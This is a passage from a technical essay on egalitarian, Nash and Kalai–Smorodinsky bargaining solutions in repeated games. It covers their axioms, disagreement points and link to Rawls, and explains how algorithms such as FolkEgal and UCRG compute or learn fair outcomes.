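| Rule | Symmetry | Scale invariance | Independence | Individual monotonicity | Strong monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Nash | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
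| Kalai–Smorodinsky | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Utilitarian | yes | no | yes | no | no |

No efficient rule can also satisfy symmetry, scale invariance, independence of irrelevant alternatives and monotonicity. Nash proved that only his rule combines efficiency with the first three, and his rule isn't monotonic. According to *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, the egalitarian rule violates only scale invariance among the standard requirements.

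Some axioms matter more than others in a given application, so counting how many each rule satisfies doesn't settle which division is fair. Yoshihara (2009), in *Distributive Justice in Bargaining Problems*, ranks the egalitarian rule above the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules on symmetry and on solidarity, the idea that people should gain or lose together. But Yoshihara ranks the Nash rule first when people produce the goods they divide and the question is how far to hold them responsible for differences between them.

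### Whose units?

Without scale invariance, a change of units can greatly change the division a rule chooses. Suppose someone divides all the second friend's payoffs by 5, as if converting them to another currency. The outcomes become (1, 0), (0, 0.2) and (0, 1), and the egalitarian rule chooses (0.5, 0.5), a fair coin toss between the friends' favourite outcomes. In the old units, this is (0.5, 2.5). The first friend therefore gets its favourite outcome half the time instead of five times out of six, although nothing about the friends or their options has changed.

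The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules choose the coin toss in both sets of units. The utilitarian rule is at least as sensitive to the choice of units as the egalitarian rule. In the old units it gives the second friend everything. In the new units the friends' utilities sum to 1 under every efficient lottery, so the rule doesn't favor any of these lotteries over the others.

Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes a split at the core of bargaining theory over whether payoffs can be compared between people. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules treat payoffs as numbers that represent each person's own preferences and can't be meaningfully compared with another person's. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules assume that the numbers measure something comparable, such as willingness to pay.

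Whether it is reasonable to compare payoffs between players depends on the application. If two firms play a pricing game and the payoffs are profits in pounds, the numbers are comparable at least as money. If the payoffs are scores that two users assigned to outcomes by feel, "equal gains" may reflect only how generously each user scores.

A common response is to normalise the payoffs so that each player's disagreement payoff becomes 0 and its best individually rational payoff becomes 1. But equalising gains after this adjustment is the same as using the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, as happened when the second friend's payoffs were divided by 5. A designer who normalises this way loses strong monotonicity, because a new outcome that raises one player's maximum also changes the units.

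Scale dependence also gives users a reason to lie. If the second friend reports payoffs a fifth of their true size, the egalitarian rule raises that friend's true payoff from 0.83 to 2.5. Scaling down one's reported payoffs has no effect under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, but Kıbrıs shows that other misreports can still help. In the tariff example, the candidate country would gain by pretending to be less averse to risk than it is.

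### The trouble with ties

The egalitarian solution in the repeated-games literature differs slightly from Kalai's rule. Suppose player 1 can gain up to 1/2 and player 2 up to 1, and neither player's gain reduces the other's. The smaller gain can't exceed 1/2, and every outcome from (1/2, 1/2) to (1/2, 1) reaches that maximum. Kalai's rule gives both players the same gain, so it selects (1/2, 1/2), even though player 2 could gain another 1/2 without reducing player 1's gain. This outcome is only weakly efficient, meaning that no alternative makes *both* players better off.

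Tossou and colleagues avoid the waste by comparing outcomes by the smaller gain and, if the smaller gains are equal, by the larger one. This ordering, called leximin (short for "lexicographic maximin"), gives (1/2, 1).

Insisting on equal gains could be even more wasteful in repeated games, because players can't always throw away part of a payoff. If the only outcomes are (0, 0) and (1/2, 1), every mixture that gives player 1 something gives player 2 twice as much. Strict equality would therefore leave both players with nothing, while maximising the smaller gain leads to (1/2, 1).

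But a small change in the available outcomes can greatly change the improved rule's choice. Suppose the rule chooses (0.5, 1), and then (0.5 + e, 0.5 + e) becomes available, where e is a small positive number. The rule switches to the new outcome because its worse-off player gains more. With e = 0.01, player 2's payoff falls from 1 to 0.51 so that player 1's can rise from 0.5 to 0.51. The Nash rule stays at (0.5, 1), and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule moves only to about (0.50, 0.98).

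Player 2 loses when the feasible set grows, which violates strong monotonicity. A different tie-break wouldn't help. Under Kalai's axioms, the players must choose (1/2 + e, 1/2 + e) once it is available, because it is efficient and gives them equal gains. If they had given player 2 more than 1/2 beforehand, adding this option would leave player 2 worse off for any small enough e. Strong monotonicity therefore requires the wasteful choice of (1/2, 1/2) in the original problem, so a designer who wants full efficiency has to give up strong monotonicity.

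DiGiovanni and Zell overlook this. They define the egalitarian solution with the tie-break and then credit it with strong monotonicity, stating as a theorem that nobody loses when one player gets additional actions. The example contradicts the theorem, since one can build a stage game in which a new action for player 1 adds exactly the outcome (1/2 + e, 1/2 + e) and leaves both security values at 0. Tossou and colleagues claim only individual monotonicity, which the example does not contradict. The new outcome raises player 1's best possible payoff, and in that case individual monotonicity does not rule out a loss for player 2.

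The jump also conflicts with Nash's wish, expressed in 1950, that the value of a game should depend continuously on the numbers that describe it. Carvalho says in *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity* that Kalai's own characterisation includes continuity as an axiom. He proves that the axiom can be dropped for feasible sets in which every weakly efficient outcome is fully efficient, because such sets have no ties to break. Many repeated games lie outside this class, and in those games a small error in an estimated payoff can change which outcome the players consider fair.

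### What happens without an agreement?

The egalitarian, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules all measure gains from the disagreement point, so someone has to decide what it is. The usual choices in a repeated game are the players' security values and their payoffs in an equilibrium of the stage game. In Game A, both choices give (0.3, 0.3), but often they differ. The game that Shoham and colleagues used to illustrate teaching has these payoffs:

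| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

The only stage-game equilibrium is (Down, Left), with payoffs (2, 1). The row player's security value is also 2, because Down always gives it at least 2. The column player can guarantee itself only 2/3, by playing Left two thirds of the time. The efficient outcomes are mixtures of (3, 2) and (4, 0). If the disagreement point is the equilibrium, the egalitarian rule gives (3, 2), where both players gain 1. If the disagreement point is the pair of security values, the rule gives about (3.11, 1.78), where both gain about 1.11. Using the security values instead of the equilibrium lowers the column player's payoff by about 0.22 a round.

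Equilibrium payoffs are arguably a better forecast of what would happen if cooperation broke down. A security value describes the worst case, in which the other player cares only about doing damage. To hold the column player down to 2/3, the row player must play Up a third of the time, which lowers its own payoff if the column player responds with Left. In Chicken the worst case is even less likely to arise by accident, because two drivers who both play safe by swerving get twice their security values.

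However, a stage game can have several equilibria, so using one as the disagreement point requires choosing among them. In Chicken, the equilibria in which one driver always swerves are already efficient, so taking one of them as the disagreement point would leave the players nothing to bargain over. It is also circular to use a fairness standard to choose an equilibrium if defining that standard requires choosing one first. Security values are unique and don't depend on a forecast. Each player's security value is also the lowest payoff the other player can force on them, which makes these values a natural basis for an agreement that rests on threats.

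Nash's 1950 model left out threats because neither bargainer could affect the other without consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended the model to cases where one can. Each player commits to a threat, and the payoffs from carrying out both threats become the disagreement point.

Under the egalitarian rule, when equal gains are possible, only the difference between the two disagreement payoffs affects the division. A player therefore benefits as much from lowering the other's disagreement payoff by 0.1 as from raising its own by 0.1. In the game above, the row player's best threat is Down and the column player's is Left. These threats lead back to (3, 2), so the row player doesn't get the extra 0.11 that it gets when the security values are the disagreement point.

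*Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) uses the axiom that a player's payoff should strictly rise with its own disagreement payoff, the fallback it receives if bargaining fails. For two players, only the egalitarian rule satisfies this axiom, independence and some standard requirements, at least when every weakly efficient outcome is fully efficient.

But when security values are the disagreement point, one player's new action can hurt the other even if it adds no new outcome. Suppose two players can split one unit in any proportion and otherwise get nothing, so the egalitarian rule gives each of them 0.5. Player 1 then acquires an action that pays it 0.5 and player 2 nothing, whatever player 2 does. The feasible set doesn't change, but player 1's security value rises to 0.5, so the rule now gives (0.75, 0.25). Kalai's strong monotonicity doesn't apply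 here because it holds the disagreement point fixed. DiGiovanni and Zell's theorem about additional actions does apply, and this example is another counterexample to it.

The disagreement point can also change as the players discover more of the game. Suppose the two friends at first know only about (1, 0) and (0, 1), and agree on (0.5, 0.5). They then learn about (0, 5) and bargain again, with (0.5, 0.5) as their fallback. The egalitarian rule leads to (0.83, 0.83), as it would have if they had known all three options from the start. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules lead to (0.7, 1.5), whereas a single negotiation over all three options would have given (0.5, 2.5). Under those rules, the friends could quarrel over whether their first agreement still counts.

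Kalai used this property, called step-by-step negotiation, to characterise rules that keep the players' gains in fixed proportions. *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* shows that a weaker version of it also helps to characterise the utilitarian rule, limited to outcomes that give both players at least their disagreement payoffs. Another axiom in that paper requires the players to choose an efficient outcome when both can have their best payoffs at the same time. If this axiom requires only weak efficiency, exactly one more rule qualifies, the egalitarian rule, even though utilitarianism and egalitarianism are usually presented as opposites.

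### The link to Rawls

Tossou and colleagues connect the egalitarian solution to the philosopher John Rawls, as do DiGiovanni and Zell. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that inequalities in society are just only if they benefit the worst off. The rule that maximises the smaller gain has the same form, and the tie-break allows player 2 to have more as long as player 1 doesn't have less.

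The egalitarian solution resembles Rawls's view less than it seems to, because it compares players' gains over what each could secure alone, whereas Rawls was concerned with how well off the worst-off people are. In the game above, the column player is the worse-off player at every efficient outcome, and a rule that maximised the worse-off player's payoff would choose (3, 2). With security values as the disagreement point, the column player gets 0.22 less under the egalitarian solution than at (3, 2), and the row player, who was already ahead, gets 0.11 more. This happens because the row player has the stronger fallback, and Rawls did not think such bargaining strength was a basis for justice.

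Rawls applied his difference principle to the main institutions of a society and to goods such as income and opportunity, which people can compare without measuring one another's satisfaction. Payoffs in a stage game may not be comparable between players in this way. His work can inspire someone to care about the smaller share, but it doesn't justify a particular choice of payoff units or disagreement point.

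### Fair on average, or fair along the way?

Even when the players agree on a division, they can carry it out in very different ways. In Game A, the egalitarian solution is to play (C, D) in 18 of every 35 rounds and (D, C) in the other 17. The players could alternate almost every round, or they could play (C, D) 18 times in a row, after which player 2 would have collected 32.4 and player 1 only 1.8. The long-run averages are the same either way.

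The difference matters if the players discount the future or might stop meeting. Suppose each round of Chicken counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, which is equivalent to a 10 per cent chance that each round will be the last. If the drivers swap roles every round, the one who goes straight first has a discounted average payoff of 0.64 and the other has 0.61. If they swap every ten rounds, these averages are 0.81 and 0.44, although their undiscounted averages are equal.

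Lotteries raise a similar problem. Tossou and colleagues define the value of a policy as an *expected* long-run average. Under that definition, the players in Game A could toss a suitably weighted coin once, before the first round, and play the winner's favourite efficient equilibrium forever. Each player's expected average would be 0.93, but the loser's actual average would be 0.3. Nash accepted such arrangements and wrote that a fair bargain might use chance to decide which of the two gains. Two people dividing an inheritance might agree with him, but players in a repeated game could share the gains by taking turns, so the loser of a toss that settles the next ten thousand rounds may not think it fair.

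A designer who cares about fairness throughout the game has to add a requirement, such as a limit on how far one player's total may run ahead of the other's. In Chicken, the totals of drivers who swap roles every round are never more than 0.75 apart, but the gap reaches 7.5 if they swap every ten rounds.

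## How can a fair outcome be computed and enforced?

Suppose both players know the full payoff table and want the egalitarian solution, with their security values as the disagreement point. They still have to work out which joint actions to play and how often. Each player also needs a reason to keep to the plan in the rounds that pay it badly. With two players, a computer can solve both problems quickly. (Learning the payoffs during play is a separate and harder problem.)

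### Two joint actions are enough

Tossou and colleagues prove that the egalitarian solution never needs to mix more than two joint actions. This holds even when two players have ten actions each and a plan could mix all 100 joint actions.

To see why, plot each joint action as a point, with player 1's payoff on the horizontal axis and player 2's on the vertical axis. The feasible payoffs form the polygon that a string pulled tight around these points would enclose. Any point inside the polygon has another feasible point above and to its right, where both players do better, so the egalitarian solution must lie on the boundary. Each corner is a joint action, and every other boundary point lies on a side between two corners, so the players can reach it by mixing those two joint actions.

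A program can therefore check every pair of joint actions, find the best mixture for each pair, and keep the pair whose mixture gives the largest minimum advantage. With 100 joint actions there are 4,950 pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly.

The best mixture of two joint actions, a and b, depends on who has the larger advantage in each. If the same player is behind in both, mixing doesn't help, and the players should choose whichever gives that player more. If player 2 leads by G_a in a and player 1 leads by G_b in b, the players can equalise their advantages by playing a with weight

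w = G_b / (G_a + G_b)

and b the rest of the time. If one of the two joint actions is better for both players, playing it alone beats the mixture, so the search must also score single joint actions. And because the score records only the smaller advantage, a program has to compare the larger one separately when scores tie.

In Game A, subtracting the security value of 0.3 from every payoff gives these advantages:

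| Joint action | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (C,C) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (C,D) | −0.2 | 1.5 |
| (D,C) | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| (D,D) | 0 | 0 |

Player 2 leads by 1.7 in (C,D), and player 1 leads by 1.8 in (D,C), so the weight on (C,D) is 1.8/3.5, or 18/35. Each player gets an advantage of 0.626 and a payoff of about 0.926, which Tossou and colleagues round to 23/25. No other pair gives a minimum advantage above 0.5, the amount the players can get from (C,C) alone. Taking turns gives each player about 0.126 more per round than constant cooperation, even though each of the two joint actions leaves one player below their security value.

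The players then need a schedule. Tossou and colleagues suggest choosing joint actions so that their observed frequencies stay close to the intended weights. Both copies can follow this rule without a public signal because they see the same history. In Game A, the rule means alternating, with one extra (C,D) every 35 rounds. Plain alternation is simpler and lowers the worse-off player's payoff by only 0.026 a round.

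### How long must a punishment last?

The proof of the folk theorem used permanent punishment to keep players to their plan, but a program with limited memory can't punish forever, and its designer may not want one mistake to end cooperation. DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, give a condition under which K rounds of punishment are enough to deter player 2:

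K·u₂ ≥ K·s₂ + r + ε

Here u₂ is player 2's average payoff under the plan, s₂ is its security value, r is the most it can gain in one round by deviating from the plan, and ε is a small safety margin. The left side is what player 2 expects over the next K rounds if it complies. The right side is what it gets if it deviates and player 1 then holds it to its security value for K rounds, plus the margin. DiGiovanni and Tewari state the condition only for player 2 because player 1 chooses and enforces the plan in their setting. If two copies enforce a plan on each other, the condition must hold for both players.

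For player 2 in Game A, r is 0.3, the gain from playing D in a (D,C) round. The condition becomes 0.926K ≥ 0.3K + 0.3 + ε, which holds for K = 1 if ε is at most about 0.326. Player 1 can gain only 0.2, by playing D in a (C,D) round, so one round is enough for player 1 too. In Chicken, r is −0.25, so alternation needs no threats.

Lopsided plans are harder to enforce. With one round of punishment and a negligible margin, the condition allows any mixture in Game A that uses (C,D) between 33 and 76 per cent of the time. Player 2's average payoff then lies between 0.6 and 1.38. Longer punishments widen this range towards the full set of efficient equilibria. But a player who gets exactly 0.3 under the plan loses nothing by being punished, so no finite punishment can deter it.

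This is a practical reason to favour the egalitarian solution, because it makes the smaller of the two players' potential losses as large as possible. It doesn't show that gains should be exactly equal, since many unequal splits pass the same test.

The egalitarian solution can fail the test when K is small and the temptation is large. In that case, DiGiovanni and Tewari look for the fairest outcome that passes. They can still search over pairs of joint actions, because the condition only sets a minimum weight on player 2's preferred joint action in each pair. In Game A with K = 1, (C,D) must have a weight of at least 1/3. Its egalitarian weight is 18/35, which is higher, so the solution stays the same.

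### Why the schedule matters

The condition assumes that player 2 expects its average payoff in each of the next K rounds. This is true in DiGiovanni and Tewari's model, where a new public random signal each round determines which of the two joint actions is played. But players who follow a fixed schedule know which joint actions are coming, so a plan that satisfies the condition on average can still fail at some points.

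Suppose the players in Game A play (C,D) 18 times and then (D,C) 17 times. If one player deviates, the other plays D for K rounds, and then both rejoin the schedule at the point it would have reached without the deviation. When the (D,C) block begins, player 2 would get nothing for 17 rounds by following the schedule. If it plays D instead, it gets 0.3 immediately and another 0.3 in each round of punishment. A one-round punishment therefore doesn't deter player 2 from deviating.

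To deter player 2 here, the punishment must last long enough to overlap the next (C,D) block. With 19 rounds of punishment, player 2 gets 6.0 over 20 rounds by deviating and 5.4 by complying. With 20 rounds of punishment, it gets 6.3 over 21 rounds by deviating and 7.2 by complying. This schedule therefore needs 20 rounds of punishment, although the averaged condition requires one.

The near-alternating schedule needs only two rounds of punishment. One round is enough except where (C,D) comes up twice in a row. There, player 1 would get 0.2 over two rounds by complying, but 0.6 by playing D and accepting one round of punishment. With a second round of punishment, player 1 would get 2.0 over three rounds by complying and only 0.9 by deviating. Keeping the players' running totals close therefore makes a plan easier to enforce as well as fairer along the way.

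Punishment also has to be believable. A player making a threat has to convince its opponent that it would carry the threat out, and the opponent has to understand that it would lose as a result (Littman and Stone, 2002). The threat in Game A is easy to believe because D is the punisher's best action in any single round.

Other threats do more harm to the player who carries them out. In the game that Shoham and colleagues used to illustrate teaching, holding the column player to its security value can reduce the row player's own average payoff to 1.67, below the 2 it could guarantee itself. If an algorithm always carries out its threats, they are credible in self-play because both players use the same algorithm, but they may not be credible to an unfamiliar opponent.

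### Littman and Stone's algorithm

Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, turned the folk theorem into a practical method for computing equilibria. At the time, nobody knew whether there was an efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input, for finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player stage game. Littman and Stone showed that there is one for the repeated game with average payoffs. Efficiency matters because an exponential algorithm soon becomes useless as the game gets bigger.

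Repeating a game makes it easier to solve. In a stage-game equilibrium, each player's strategy must be a best response to the other's, so neither can be chosen on its own. In a repeated game, the algorithm can choose the outcome separately from the threats that deter players from deviating.

The threats come from solving two zero-sum games. In the first, player 2 tries only to minimize player 1's payoff. The solution gives player 1's security value, a defensive strategy that guarantees player 1 at least that value, and an attacking strategy that player 2 can use to hold player 1 to it. The second game reverses the roles. Zero-sum matrix games are easy to solve. The remaining step, finding a mixture of joint actions that gives both players more than their security values, is also easy.

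Each player then follows a set sequence of actions and punishes the other player for departing from it. This is a finite-state strategy, so a player has to remember only a limited amount, such as its place in the sequence and whether it is currently punishing. The strategy can also have a short description. To repeat one joint action 18,000 times and another 17,000 times, a program needs to store only the two joint actions and two counts, not a list of 35,000 moves.

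*Repeated games for multiagent systems* (Burkov and Chaib-draa, 2013) describes this algorithm as an exception among learning algorithms for repeated games. Most such algorithms end up drawing their actions from a fixed distribution, as though they met a new opponent every round, so in a Prisoner's Dilemma they end up always defecting.

Littman and Stone's algorithm is for two-player games, and Burkov and Chaib-draa cite a 2008 result by Borgs and colleagues as a reason not to expect a comparably efficient method for games with more players. The algorithm also commits a player to a plan, so, as DiGiovanni and Tewari note, the player can't learn to do better against an opponent whose fixed strategy offers more than the cooperative outcome. Combining threats like the algorithm's with learning is a further problem.

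### When each round has many moves

The algorithm takes a payoff table, but in many interactions a single round is a long series of moves. Two robots crossing a room may take several steps before either arrives, and each can react to where the other is. A stochastic game represents this with a set of states, such as the robots' positions, and rules for how the players' moves lead from one state to the next. The players repeat the whole stochastic game, starting from the same state each round. A table listing every strategy for it would be infinitely large, because a round can last any number of steps.

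Munoz de Cote and Littman designed an algorithm called FolkEgal for these games. It works as follows.

1. *Find the security values.* FolkEgal solves two zero-sum games, as before, but each is now a stochastic game. It uses value iteration, which repeatedly improves an estimate of what each state is worth. This also produces the attacking strategies. FolkEgal then subtracts the security values from the payoffs, so that it can work with advantages.
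2. *Find each player's best case.* FolkEgal imagines a single controller moving both players, and computes the joint plan that is best for player 1 and the one that is best for player 2. Munoz de Cote and Littman call these the "friend" solutions. If player 1 has no more than an equal advantage even in its own best case, that plan is already the egalitarian solution, because nothing can raise the smaller advantage further. The same holds for player 2.
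3. *Search between the two.* Otherwise, call player 1's best case R and player 2's best case L. FolkEgal finds weights on the two players' advantages that make L and R equally good, and computes the joint plan with the highest weighted total. If this plan is no better than L and R, then the line between them is part of the boundary, and the solution is the mixture of L and R that equalises the advantages. If it is better, it replaces L or R, depending on which player it favours, and the search repeats.
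4. *Add the threats.* The players follow the resulting plan and use the attacking strategies against a deviator. If the smaller advantage is negligible, there is nothing to share, and both play defensively.

In Game A, the search would end at its first step. R is (D,C) and L is (C,D). With weights of 0.514 on player 1 and 0.486 on player 2, both outcomes have a weighted total of 0.926. (C,C) scores 0.8, so no plan improves on the line between L and R. If (C,C) gave each player 1.2, it would score 1.2 and replace L or R, and the search would confirm it as the solution at the next step.

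Each step of the search solves a single-controller planning problem, for which efficient methods exist, so FolkEgal is efficient as long as it needs few steps. At every stage, the search has ruled out all payoffs beyond certain lines through L and R. Any improvement must therefore lie inside the triangle formed by these lines and the line from L to R. In Game A, the corners of this triangle are (C,D), (D,C) and the unreachable point where both players get 1.8.

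Munoz de Cote and Littman show that each step at least halves the area of the triangle, and that stopping when the area is ν loses at most √(2ν) in the smaller advantage. If the initial area is ν₀, getting the error below ε takes at most about log₂(2ν₀/ε²) steps.

The logarithm keeps this number small. If ν₀ is 10,000, which is possible with payoffs up to 100, 28 steps bring the error below 0.01 and 35 bring it below 0.001. FolkEgal finds only an approximate equilibrium because an exact one may require numbers of unlimited precision.

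### Five grid games

Munoz de Cote and Littman tested FolkEgal on five small games they had designed. Two players start in different cells of a grid, and at each step both choose to move in one of four directions or stand still. Reaching a goal adds 100 to a player's score and ends the round, but both players can score if they arrive simultaneously. Each move subtracts 1, or 10 in the asymmetric game, while standing still subtracts nothing. If both try to enter the same cell, a coin flip decides who gets it. After each step, the round continues with probability 0.95.

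They compared FolkEgal with three versions of value iteration. Security-VI assumes the other player is trying to do harm, and friend-VI assumes the other player is trying to help. CE-VI uses a correlated equilibrium in each state, so it can coordinate the players' moves, but it doesn't add punishments in later rounds. The table gives the expected payoffs per round, with a single number where both players get the same payoff.

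| Game | Security-VI | Friend-VI | CE-VI | FolkEgal | Change in total, CE-VI to FolkEgal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 0 | 45.7 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 0 |
| Chicken | 43.7 | 42.7 | 88.3, 43.7 | 83.6 | +35.2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 46.5 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 88.8 | +84.6 |
| Compromise | 0 | −20 | 68.2, 70.1 | 78.7 | +19.1 |
| Asymmetric | 0 | −200 | 32.1, 42.1 | 37.2 | +0.1 |

In the coordination game, the players only have to pass each other without colliding, and CE-VI and FolkEgal both do this. Friend-VI does badly in most of the games because each player plans as if the other will get out of the way. In the compromise game, the two Friend-VI players walk into each other until the round ends at random, after 20 steps on average.

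In the grid version of Chicken, both players want the quick route through the centre. CE-VI gives it to one player and sends the other down a side passage, where it gets through only half the time. Under FolkEgal, one player goes through the centre first, then waits beside the goal so both can enter together. They alternate who goes first. Because of the waiting, the player CE-VI favours gets 4.7 less than under CE-VI, but the other player gets 39.9 more.

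The Prisoner's Dilemma has a shared goal two steps away and a private goal for each player three steps away. Each player does better by heading for the shared goal, whatever the other does, but if both head there, only one reaches it. Munoz de Cote and Littman expected FolkEgal to send both players to their private goals. It found a slightly better solution, in which one player walks to the shared goal and waits outside until the other has reached its private goal. This saves a step, and the players take turns benefiting from it.

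In the compromise game, neither player can reach its goal unless the other steps aside. In CE-VI's solution, player A walks into B's goal and waits there, which keeps B from scoring but lets it pass. Once both are three steps from their goals, they walk to them together. In FolkEgal's solution, one player steps into the space between the goals while the other waits in front of its own goal, and both score after five steps.

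Player A has the worse position in the asymmetric game because B blocks A's nearer goal and can also beat A to the far side of the grid. In CE-VI's solution, B hangs back one square so that both players reach their far goals together, which gives A 32.1 and B 42.1. FolkEgal uses the same plan in about nine rounds out of ten. In the remaining rounds, B moves aside and loses 10, while A gets 85 from its nearer goal, so both average 37.2.

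FolkEgal's total was at least as high as CE-VI's in every game, but fairness doesn't explain most of the gains. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the extra 84.6 comes from threats that make cooperation possible, and an algorithm with the same threats and a less equal target could have gained almost as much. The asymmetric game is the clearest test of equal division, because FolkEgal moves about 5 a round from B to A there and leaves the total almost unchanged.

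Equal gains reduced the total only slightly in that game because B loses almost exactly as much by moving aside as A gains. Game A is similar, with a total of 1.85 under the egalitarian solution and a maximum of 1.9. For the two friends with very unequal stakes, however, equal gains reduced the total from 5 to 1.67. None of Munoz de Cote and Littman's games has a trade-off that steep, so we can't tell from them how much fairness might reduce the total in general.

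The plans in these games also need only short punishments. No player can score more than 100 in a round. In Chicken, FolkEgal's plan gives each player at least 83.1 every round, so a player who deviates gains at most 16.9. One round of punishment then holds that player to its security value of 43.7, which is at least 39.4 less than the plan would give. One round is also enough in the coordination game, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the compromise game. In the asymmetric game, B might gain up to 110 by refusing to move aside, but three rounds of punishment are enough to deter it. If the rounds that favour A are spread evenly, B expects 42.1 in each of those three rounds and would get nothing if A attacked, so it would lose about 126.

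## Can two copies learn a fair outcome when payoffs are unknown?

Two copies that know the payoff table can compute the egalitarian solution before the first round. Without the table, they have to estimate payoffs from noisy rewards while they play, and one of them may miss a good payoff in each round of exploration. Tossou and colleagues designed an algorithm for this, UCRG (Upper Confidence for Repeated Games). They proved that two copies of it approach the egalitarian solution, and that no algorithm can guarantee this as quickly as a single learner can usually find its best action.

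In their setting, each joint action has a fixed but unknown average reward for each player. When the players choose a joint action, each receives a random reward between 0 and 1 whose mean is that player's average. Both then see both actions and both rewards.

### Measuring the shortfall

Tossou and colleagues measure success by *individual rational regret*. Let Vᵢ be player i's egalitarian payoff. After T rounds, player i's shortfall is T·Vᵢ minus the total reward it has received. The regret is the larger of the two players' shortfalls.

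One player's surplus therefore can't make up for the other's shortfall. In Game A, plain alternation leaves player 2 about 0.026 per round short of its egalitarian payoff, and the regret grows by that amount each round even though player 1 gets slightly more than its own egalitarian payoff. The measure also uses the rewards players received rather than expected rewards, so it would show the loser's shortfall if the copies settled the whole game with one coin toss.

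### How UCRG works

UCRG divides the game into epochs and follows one plan within each. A new epoch starts once the copies have played some joint action about as often in the current epoch as in all earlier epochs combined, so epochs tend to get longer. With four joint actions, 100,000 rounds contain at most about 70 epochs. At the start of each epoch, UCRG does the following.

1. *Estimate the rewards.* For each joint action, it averages each player's rewards so far and puts a confidence interval around the average. The interval's half-width is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the copies have played that joint action. After 10,000 rounds of a game with four joint actions, with an allowed failure probability of 1 per cent, the interval is about ±0.24 for a joint action played 100 times and ±0.05 for one played 2,500 times.
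2. *Build the optimistic game.* It replaces every average with the top of its interval, for both players at once.
3. *Estimate the security values from below.* It finds each player's safest strategy in the optimistic game, then works out how badly that strategy could do if every reward were at the bottom of its interval. Being optimistic about a player's advantage means using a low estimate of its security value.
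4. *Compute the egalitarian plan.* It subtracts these security values and searches over pairs of joint actions, as it would with known payoffs.

Optimism is a standard way to balance exploring with earning rewards. If the plan yields as much as the optimistic game suggests, the copies lose nothing by following it. If it yields less, they use the low rewards to correct their estimates.

Optimism alone isn't enough, so UCRG departs from the plan in three situations. It uses a tolerance that shrinks as the game goes on. In the example above, the tolerance falls from about 0.16 after 10,000 rounds to 0.04 after a million.

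- *The security values are too uncertain.* The copies play the joint action that contributes most to the uncertainty. In Game A, they need this rule to learn about (D,D), which determines both security values but has no place in the egalitarian plan.
- *A near-tie could cost one player a lot.* When two outcomes give the worse-off player almost the same gain, a small estimation error can change which one counts as fair. UCRG looks for a single joint action that gives one player more than the plan does and leaves the other within the tolerance of its planned gain. If there is one, the copies play it.
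- *The plan's own payoffs are too uncertain.* While a near-tie keeps the copies away from the plan, they may collect too little data to judge whether the tie is real. They then play whichever joint action in the plan is responsible for the largest error.

The rule for near-ties relaxes the egalitarian standard by letting one player give up a small amount to save the other from a large loss. The amount a player can give up shrinks towards zero over time.

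The copies never send each other messages. They have seen the same rewards, so they calculate the same estimates and the same plan. Within an epoch, they follow the plan by matching frequencies to weights, as they would with known payoffs, and a fixed ordering settles ties. Each copy works out the next joint action and plays its own half of it. (The published pseudocode is ambiguous about this step. If it compares frequencies before the next move, it can select a joint action that has no place in the plan and that nobody has played, because a frequency of zero already matches a weight of zero.)

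Two copies of UCRG therefore behave like one learner that controls both players. They don't have to discover that fairness is a good goal or infer each other's intentions, because the designer has settled both. They still have to estimate the unknown payoffs, which is a hard statistical problem.

### How fast can they learn?

Tossou and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regret after T rounds is at most of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero at a rate of about T^(−1/3). The bound covers both players, and the copies don't need to know T in advance.

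However, the guarantee is weak for games of moderate length. The table shows the full bound, divided by the number of rounds, for a game with four joint actions and a failure probability of 1 per cent.

| Rounds | Guaranteed maximum shortfall per round |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.47 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.21 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.09 |

Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, a shortfall of 0.47 is very large. Tossou and colleagues use a family of games built around the near-tie problem to show that no algorithm can improve the exponent, though a better one might improve the constants.

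Suppose each player has three actions. One joint action gives average payoffs of (0.5, 1), and the other eight give (0.5, 0.5). Both security values are 0.5, so the egalitarian solution is (0.5, 1). But if one of the eight instead gives (0.5 + e, 0.5 + e), where e is small, it becomes the egalitarian solution, because it is the only outcome that gives player 1 more than the security value.

The copies can look for this better joint action or ignore the possibility, and either choice can be expensive.

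- *Looking.* The average of n noisy rewards is typically off by about 1/√n, so the copies need about 1/e² plays to detect a difference of e. If the better joint action doesn't exist, each of these plays costs player 2 half a point. The total cost is of order 1/e².
- *Ignoring it.* If the better joint action does exist, player 1 loses e in every round, or eT in total.

The two losses are equal when 1/e² = eT, which gives e = T^(−1/3) and a loss of T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, the hardest difference to handle is about 0.01, and the loss is on the order of 10,000.

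A single learner choosing between two options learns faster. If one option is worse by e, the learner loses only e each time it tries that option, so 1/e² trials lose 1/e in total. Setting 1/e equal to eT gives e = T^(−1/2) and a loss of √T, or about 1,000 over a million rounds. Learning to be fair is slower because the copies lose a large, fixed amount for each piece of evidence about a small difference.

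Tossou and colleagues' formal proof, given in full in the 2019 version, uses a randomly drawn game. Half the time the game has no better joint action, and otherwise it has one in a random position. Any algorithm has large average regret over these draws, so it must have large regret in at least one of the games. More joint actions mean more places to look, which adds a factor of |A|^(1/3), where |A| is the number of joint actions. But the games depend on T, because e shrinks as T grows, so the result doesn't show that regret must grow this fast in any one fixed game.

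### Are ties the only cause?

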